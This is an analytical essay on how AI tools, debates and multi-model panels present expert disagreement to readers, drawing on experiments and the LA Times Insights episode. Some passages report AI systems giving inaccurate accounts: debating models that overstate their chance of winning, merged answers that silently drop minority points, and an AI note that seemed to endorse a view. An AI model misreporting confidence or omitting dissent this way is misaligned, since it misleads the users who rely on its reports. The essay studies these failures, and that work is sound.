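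How a writer words uncertainty may matter more than whether they mention it. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of COVID-19 statistics with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figures but not in their source. Saying only that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust in both. If the same holds for disputes, "12 of 20 specialists think so" should reduce trust less than "some experts disagree", but the study did not test this.

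Readers' existing views also affect how they react. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which reports of disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another experiment they describe, people who trusted scientists backed an environmental policy more when they learned that a larger share of experts agreed, but people who distrusted scientists backed it less, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that stating uncertainty would reduce trust more the better the evidence fitted a reader's existing beliefs. Readers may resent being told that the evidence for their own view is uncertain.

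*Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026), a study of articles about brain imaging, suggests that trust may depend on whether the scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers will tolerate. An average effect near zero can therefore hide gains in trust among some readers and losses among others.

### When the uncertainty comes out later

The main risk of hiding uncertainty is that readers may find out, and studies that measure trust right after people read a message miss this risk. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Some read a version that also mentioned uncertainty. When the evidence then changed, the authority lost less trust among people who had read that version.

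*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from another experiment, by Batteux and colleagues. People heard a government representative describe how well a vaccine worked, with more or less certainty, and then learned that it worked less well than stated. Trust generally fell, but less among those who had heard the less certain message. Stating the uncertainty had not necessarily lowered trust to begin with.

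Both experiments concern a source that was too sure and turned out to be wrong. Hiding a dispute among experts is different because the source knows about the dissent. When readers of the CIA's unclassified paper of October 2002 later learned that it had left out INR's alternative view on Iraq, they had reason to doubt the agency's candor as well as its judgment. The loss of trust could therefore be larger than in the vaccine experiments, but neither experiment can show by how much.

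A language model may omit a minority view without anyone having decided to hide it, for example because training made familiar answers more likely. A user who later discovers the omission cannot tell whether anyone hid the view on purpose.

### Opposing views at the Los Angeles Times

On 3 March 2025 the Los Angeles Times launched Insights, a tool that added AI-generated text to some opinion articles. The newspaper's owner, Soon-Shiong (2025), announced it in *A letter to readers* as a way to show readers a wide range of perspectives. The tool estimated where an article fell on the political spectrum, summarized its ideas, and offered different views from various sources. The newspaper's editorial staff did not create the analysis.

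One of the first articles was a column by Gustavo Arellano about the 100th anniversary of a Ku Klux Klan rally in Anaheim, California. More than 20,000 people had attended, and Arellano argued that the city should not forget the Klan's role in its history. Insights added a note that local historical accounts occasionally presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (Associated Press, 2025) quotes a second note, which reported that unnamed critics argue that attention to the Klan's past influence distracts from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city.

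Many people read the first note as sympathy for the Klan, and some canceled their subscriptions, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported that the newspaper removed the tool from the column a day after the launch. It kept using Insights on other opinion articles. At a staff meeting in April, the managing editor, Hector Becerra, said that the note had not defended the Klan, but that some people misread it because it was written so passively and almost backwards. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* also reports Arellano's complaint that news coverage had left out the note's last four words.

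Those four words change the meaning, because with them the sentence can be read as a criticism of local historians for playing down the threat. But Insights had put the sentence among the views that differ from the column, where readers expect an argument against the writer. A model can therefore describe a position accurately, even critically, and still appear to endorse it because of where the description is placed.

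The note also named no historian, gave no date and cited no evidence, so it lacked most of what a faithful account needs. Its only indication of the view's weight was the word "occasionally", which left readers to guess whether historians took the view seriously or merely found it in old local histories. The second note instead addressed a question of values, what a city should choose to remember. Presenting the two together as "different views" made a claim about the Klan's nature look like a matter of opinion too.

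A tool that has to supply opposing views for an article is likely to produce one even where the facts are not in dispute. Allowing it to answer that it found no serious opposing view would reduce that risk. Insights also labeled a column by Matt Lewis "center-left", although he describes himself as a Reagan Republican. Lewis supposed this was because he had criticized President Trump. He found the label amusing, but he liked the tool and thought its counterpoints were fair. Paul Thornton, a former letters editor, told the Associated Press that hiring more journalists would have improved the opinion pages more.

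The episode shows how a note like this can go wrong, but not how such notes affect readers' beliefs. In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), Chen, Zhang and Cao describe an online experiment on uncertainty in AI answers about a disputed scientific topic. Their results suggest that people judge AI-generated text more by its content than by the role the AI is given. If so, findings about news stories may apply fairly well to AI answers. Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides of political issues tend to approve of balanced AI answers, but a reader can approve of an answer and still misjudge how expert opinion is divided.

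### Ways of showing weight

Koehler also reviewed earlier experiments on how to present the balance of opinion. Kortenkamp and Basten found that labeling an expert as one of the few who disagreed did not entirely correct false balance. Dixon and colleagues gave readers figures on the expert consensus that vaccines do not cause autism. The figures protected readers' own beliefs better when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. The table lists these results with the others.

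| Way of showing weight | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts on each side | Koehler | Readers used it, but opposing comments still weakened the impression of consensus |
| Label for a minority expert | Kortenkamp and Basten | Helped only in part |
| Statement of the evidence after the arguments | Imundo and Rapp | Perceived consensus did not fall |
| Numbers with a photograph of scientists | Dixon and colleagues | Worked better than numbers alone |
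| Numbers before or after the comments | Koehler | No detectable difference |
| Majority or minority comment first | Koehler | No detectable effect on perceived agreement, but some on policy |
| Two typical comments instead of two extreme ones | Koehler | Critics seemed to agree more than with numbers alone |

People were more likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide policy when the supporting comment came before the opposing one. Their average rating was 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.87 when the opposing comment came first. Koehler ran several tests for effects of order and found only this one, so it could be due to chance. Still, a model that always puts the same side first might influence readers slightly, and developers could avoid this by varying the order.

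Quoting only moderates can hide a dispute that extreme quotations would exaggerate, as the last row shows. Koehler gave some people two excerpts from middling reviews of each film, and they perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the numbers did.

Koehler also suggested, but didn't test, quoting experts in proportion to their numbers. If 12 of 20 experts hold position A, six hold B and two hold C, a writer could quote six supporters of A, three of B and one of C. This might keep readers from starting with the assumption that experts are evenly split. But ten quotations make a long answer, and six people making much the same point add little to a reader's understanding of A.

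A chart might convey the proportions in less space. Gustafson and Rice left visual displays out of their review, so it does not show whether a bar chart or a grid of small figures works better than a sentence. Photographs helped in the vaccine experiment, and Koehler thought a more vivid display of the numbers might compete better with vivid comments. A fair test would give every reader the same comments and change only the display. It would also include questions on which experts are closely divided, to check that the display does not simply push everyone toward the majority.

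All these methods depend on knowing how many experts hold each view, and on many questions nobody has counted. In those cases, the writer should avoid phrases such as "most experts", which imply a count. For example, a model's answer about when P versus NP will be settled could mention that the last poll is out of date, whereas "experts are divided" would leave readers to imagine an even split.

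## Debates and panels of AI voices

A multi-voice format gives each position its own speaker instead of describing every position in one text, so no side depends on a rival's description of it. But giving two speakers equal time can create false balance. Several companies now offer these formats, and researchers have tested how the voices behave and how well people judge their arguments.

### Formats in use

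In a scripted debate, two models argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The supervisor reads the debate and picks a winner, so the format was meant to end in a verdict. A reader can still use the transcript without picking a winner.

In a persona dialogue, one model plays several parts. Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) suggests a panel that includes a skeptic, an implementation lead, a citation checker and a final synthesizer. The guide presents the panel as a way to avoid anchoring on the first answer, not as a way to force a model to give the true one. But a skeptic or a citation checker does not represent a position that experts hold. *Tree-of-Debate* (2025) suits expert disagreement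 better because each persona defends a research paper. The system then uses the debate to summarize how the papers differ, and a reader can check each persona's claims against its paper.

Google's Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, turns a user's documents into a recorded conversation between two AI hosts. Google added a debate option in September 2025, according to Android Authority's *NotebookLM can now argue with itself over your notes* (2025). Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* describes the option as a formal debate for exploring multiple perspectives, and says the recordings should reflect the documents rather than the hosts' opinions. These aims can conflict if a user uploads five papers from one side of a dispute, because the documents may contain little for the second host to argue.

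Other products put whole answers side by side. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes Council, a mode in which one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report. A third model, the judge, adds a cover letter on where the reports agree, where they diverge, and what each contributes. Users can also read both reports in full. But unless users select Council, they get Critique, in which one model drafts a single report and another improves it.

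### Where the verdict comes back

Most panels end with a model that reads the other outputs and writes a response for the user. This model can give a single verdict however much the others disagreed. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, Perplexity's system sends a question to three models, and a synthesizer then resolves conflicts where possible and writes one answer. The answer highlights where the models diverged, so the user can still see some of the disagreement.

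*pAI/MSc* (2026) is a system for research on machine learning theory in which three models write drafts separately and criticize one another's work over several rounds. A synthesis model must then address their disagreements, choose between alternatives with stated reasons, and produce "a single authoritative output". The developers avoided a majority vote because they expected it to give the blandest result. Stating the reasons is better than silently dropping the rejected alternatives, but the reader still gets the version the model chose.

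A verdict can also start to form before the final text is written. In a design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, several models answer independently, then rank one another's anonymized answers, and a chair writes the final text. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) applied this design to written cases of eye disease. The chair sees the rankings as well as the answers, so an unusual answer may already be ranked low when the chair reads it.

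Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, measured what a model leaves out when it merges other models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without searching. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, first sorted the three drafts into notes on claims, agreements and conflicts, then wrote the final answer from the notes alone. For comparison, Grok also merged the same drafts in one step. Another model checked every draft and final answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain.

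| Points found in | Number of points | Kept by the two-step merge | Kept by the one-step merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three drafts | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two drafts | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One draft | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |

About half of the points that only one model made disappeared, although the analyst was told that agreement among the drafts does not establish truth. The answer should have included these points, so the analyst was not just removing mistakes. Some of the loss may be measurement error, because a grader that wrongly credits one draft with a point will then record that point as lost. The points were also facts, calculations and sources more often than positions in a dispute, so the table doesn't show how often a minority view survives. Still, positions that only one voice raises seem the most likely to be dropped.

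The saved notes show where a detail changed, which a reader cannot learn from the final answer alone. For a question about New Zealand's steel market, the analyst's notes included a warning to the writer not to combine conflicting quantities into "a false average" without stating the methods. For a question about insurance for journalists, the notes recorded that a ranking of insurers was left out because nobody had compared the policies' wording. It is less clear that the extra step improves answers overall. The two-step merge scored 1.9 points higher out of 100 on all the questions, but 1.7 points lower on the 68 where both methods ran on the same listed version of Grok.

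### Whether the voices stay distinct

A debate is of little use if both speakers express the same view in different words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) expected this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which they had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments. Developers train models to be truthful, so a model defending a false claim may reinterpret it until it is true. The researchers therefore told each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a broader position on the topic. For example, a debater denying that supersonic airliners ever had a market had to argue as if they had never existed.

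Political personas can also converge. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used Llama 3.2, a fairly small model, to play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral speaker. The Republican and the Democrat disagreed clearly about an abortion ban. In the climate change debate, all three opposed building a plant because of its environmental impact. On illegal immigration, the neutral speaker was much closer to the Democrat. A listener relying on these debates would hear no Republican case for the plant and might mistake a partisan position for the neutral one.

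Using a different model for each voice should help, but probably less than one would expect from the number of models, because different models often give similar answers. A panel can only offer positions that its models produce, even when its members disagree. The safest way to keep a voice distinct is to base it on what a named expert has written, much as *Tree-of-Debate* bases its voices on papers. Doing so may also avoid some of the weakness of assigned dissent.

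### What debate adds to a vote

Developers often let the voices respond to one another, hoping that the better argument will win. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this on seven sets of questions in subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Five copies of a model answered each question. The researchers either counted the first answers as votes or let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own before voting.

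| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama3.1-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote did better than the debates on average, and more rounds made the debates worse. Choi and colleagues explain why debate might not help with a simple model of how copies change their minds. Suppose each copy puts a weight of 3 on answer A and 2 on answer B, and so answers A with a probability of 3/5, or 60 per cent. Five copies answer. Each copy then adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every copy that gave it, including itself. If four copies said A, the probability of A rises to (3 + 4) ÷ (5 + 5) = 70 per cent. If only one did, it falls to (3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 40 per cent. On average three of the five say A, so the expected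 probability after the round is

(3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 5) = 60 per cent,

which is what it was before. The same holds in every later round. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale, the idea behind the Martingale Score. Here it means that debate does not make the right answer more likely on average, so any gain comes from the vote. A particular debate can still drift a long way. Two users who ask the same question may see the copies move toward A in one transcript and toward B in the other.

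The proof assumes that copies count answers without judging the reasons behind them, and that the copies a debater hears from believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the debater does. Debate could help if a copy can recognize a better argument, and there are signs of this in medicine. When the copies played different roles, such as a doctor and a psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2 per cent on medical questions, against 82.4 per cent for a vote. On school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7 per cent and debate 80.3. All of these models are small by current standards.

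Voting among copies of a model exaggerates small leads, which is a drawback when the aim is to report a disagreement. If each copy answers A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise, a vote of five copies picks A in 68 per cent of cases, and a vote of 101 copies picks it in about 98 per cent. With 101 copies, the user almost always sees A, although each copy would answer B 40 per cent of the time. Reporting the vote count would avoid this, as long as the user understands that it counts samples from one model, not experts.

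Choi and colleagues also improved their debates by telling a copy to keep its answer whenever it matched the majority. That is sensible for arithmetic, but on an unsettled question it would protect the majority view, because only copies in the minority could change their answers.

### Confident speakers, compliant minorities

Readers may use a speaker's confidence to decide whom to believe. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether debating models' confidence is accurate. Ten models debated six policy proposals in three rounds. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100 per cent, so the average should be 50.

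| Debate | Average confidence, first round | Average confidence, last round | Debates where both sides ended very confident (at least about 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Hearing the other side's arguments made the models more confident. The models predate mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. Prasad and Nguyen asked the models how likely they were to win, and a good debater can expect to win with a position it thinks is false. People are overconfident too. College debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average.

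Tone may also be a poor guide to how certain an AI speaker is. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), which had personas argue about moral dilemmas, found that confidence tended to rise during a debate while appeals to emotion, authority and logic became less intense. A speaker that sounds more measured by the end may therefore have become more certain. Readers of an expert disagreement need to know how confident the experts themselves are, and an AI speaker can report that only if its sources state it.

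When models discuss a question among themselves instead of arguing for assigned sides, those in the minority are more likely to change their answers than those in the majority. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, answer individually and then deliberate. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, and copies in the majority 8 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54 per cent for the minority and 5 per cent for the majority.

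The researchers instructed some copies to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. When no consensus was required, copies with the true belief were more likely to give up a correct minority answer (26 per cent of the time) than copies with the false belief were to give up a wrong one (18 per cent). In panels of seven that mixed five different models, the pattern reversed, with correct minority answers given up 11 per cent of the time and wrong ones 28 per cent. Those panels also had varied demographic personas, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using different models. On a question with no known answer, a developer would see only agreement in the final text and could not tell whether the panel had dropped a correct answer or a wrong one.

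### MEDLEY and the minority diagnosis

Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, researchers at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Sweden, propose giving the same patient's details to many AI models and showing the doctor how their diagnoses differ, instead of resolving the disagreement. They describe the method in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which a journal published in 2026. The models first work in parallel. Software then compares their answers and links them to what is known about each model's training. Finally, the doctor sees the most common diagnosis alongside the others, each labeled with the models that produced it.

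The team's prototype sends invented cases to more than 30 language models. It lists a diagnosis as primary if at least 30 per cent of the models give it, as an alternative at 10 to 29 per cent, and as a minority diagnosis below that. The minority category requires more than ten models, because in a panel of ten, a diagnosis given by a single model reaches 10 per cent and counts as an alternative.

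In one invented case, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin has chest pain, fatigue and occasional fever. Four models each gave a different diagnosis: two kinds of inflammation around the heart, an anxiety disorder, and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that is easy to miss where it is rare. The software identified heart inflammation as the common theme but kept familial Mediterranean fever on the list, with a note on the regional data supporting it. Across 12 invented cases, agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48 to 95 per cent and was lower for rare or regional conditions.

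The proposal is meant to keep a merged answer from hiding disagreement, but its default screen could still hide some of it. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi explains that doctors would at first see only the consensus and a sign of how uncertain it is. They could open the other diagnoses, and in routine cases with high agreement the system would show less. This prevents overload. But if 29 of 30 models miss a rare disease, agreement is high, and the one correct diagnosis is in the part of the screen that a busy doctor is least likely to open. INR's dissent on Iraq was similarly easy to miss, in an estimate that few senators read to the end. A better rule for what to show might also depend on how dangerous it would be to miss the minority diagnosis.

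Abtahi contrasts MEDLEY with systems in which one model plays a cardiologist and then a neurologist, since both roles rely on the same training. That is a fair point, but models from different companies can also share training data and errors. A diagnosis that only one model gives may be a mistake, and the researchers expect doctors to treat even invented findings as hypotheses to check, which takes time. Nobody has tested the system with real patients. Abtahi wants trials that compare doctors who use it with doctors who use one model or none.

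MEDLEY counts models rather than doctors or studies. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) uses a panel of models to read experts' work instead of imitating experts. Several models independently score how far each published paper agrees or disagrees with rival hypotheses about predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The scores place each paper in a three-dimensional space, where the distance between two papers measures how much their findings conflict. If the models score the same paper differently, that reflects only their uncertainty about what it means. This separation seems right for a report on expert disagreement, because readers can distinguish conflict in the literature from disagreement among the models.

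### How well people judge AI debates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

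| Participants | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped the mainstream group and the skeptics by about the same amount. Its advantage over consultancy, the format with a single adviser, came mostly from the mainstream group, whom the adviser often talked out of correct answers. Among skeptics, the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

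Consultancy is a harsh stand-in for an ordinary chatbot because it assigns the adviser's side at random. The published figures allow a rough correction. Participants were right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for the true answer and 37 per cent when it argued for the false one. If an adviser were right a share p of the time, participants would be right in 84p + 37(1 − p) per cent of sessions, which exceeds the 70 per cent for debate once p is above about 0.7. So on questions a model usually gets right, people may do better with its plain answer than with a debate. The case for debate is stronger when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, as is usual with unsettled questions.

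Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancy, in which they heard one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50 per cent.

Debates did not remove confirmation bias, however. Among people who began with a wrong answer, 62 per cent of those with low confidence corrected it after a debate, compared with only 33 per cent of those with high confidence. *Tree-of-Debate* describes earlier work in which Liang and colleagues had personas argue for and against an answer before a judge, to stop a model from confirming its own reasoning. This addresses the model's bias rather than the reader's. *ArguMentor* (2024) is a tool for readers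 that shows counterarguments beside opinion articles. In a survey before its final design, a few participants admitted that they avoided articles from the other side, and a few had trouble imagining what that side would say. A second voice could help people imagine the other side's arguments, but those who avoid opposing articles can also skip an opposing speaker.

In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues compared human judges with AI judges weaker than the debaters. They used 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The study had five conditions and 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate on the statement they had to judge. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3 to 48.8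 per cent, a change too small to be meaningful.

The gain from debate is statistically significant but easy to overstate. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so people who became unsure and guessed again would also have improved. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, too few to show that their final scores of 57.6 and 48.8 per cent really differ. Combining separate judgments worked better. Groups that voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident members' votes, rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate added nothing.

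Debate did not reliably help the AI judges. When the researchers gave them no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. An AI judge at the end of a panel may therefore give a worse verdict after a debate that would have helped a person. Some of the models were already old in October 2026, so the pattern may not hold for the judges in current products.

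*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation alone shifted judgments by 8.6 percentage points among 369 participants.

### Testing debates on open questions

All of these experiments on readers used questions with known answers and measured whether people found the truth. That is what a supervisor of AI systems needs, but someone reading about an open dispute needs an accurate picture of it. The two goals can conflict. Suppose nearly everyone who reads a debate about whether P equals NP decides that it doesn't. They would agree with most theorists, and the debate would probably count as a success in a judging experiment once someone proved them right. But they might still believe that theorists are evenly split, because each side had one speaker.

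Researchers could test this directly. They would choose questions with recent expert polls, some lopsided and some close, and randomly assign readers to one of four formats:

1. An ordinary answer from one model.
2. A debate between two AI voices, with no information about the number of experts on each side.
3. The same debate, with the poll's figures.
4. A plain summary of the positions, with the same figures.

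Afterward, readers would estimate what share of experts holds each view and say how divided the field seems. They would also name a finding that would change an expert's mind and write the best argument for each side, which people on that side could grade. The researchers would ask for readers' own opinions separately, since a change of opinion on an open question is neither a success nor a failure. If readers' estimates of the majority's share have a standard deviation of about 20 points, 250 readers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two formats.

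The most likely result is mixed. Debates may help readers explain both sides, since each speaker has to answer objections, but they may also make lopsided questions look close. Stating how many experts hold each view might only partly correct that impression, as in Koehler's experiments. Those experiments are the closest test of what readers believe about experts, but they used short written comments rather than AI speakers who answer each other.

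*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) comes close in another way, because its topics had no correct answer. The researchers recorded 391 people's views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs, before and after they read other people's comments. The study measured how reading a discussion changed opinions, but not whether readers understood how opinion was divided. The researchers also gave AI personas each participant's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality traits, but the personas reproduced the changes in opinion poorly. Developers who want to know how a debate affects readers will have to recruit people, because simulated readers may react differently.
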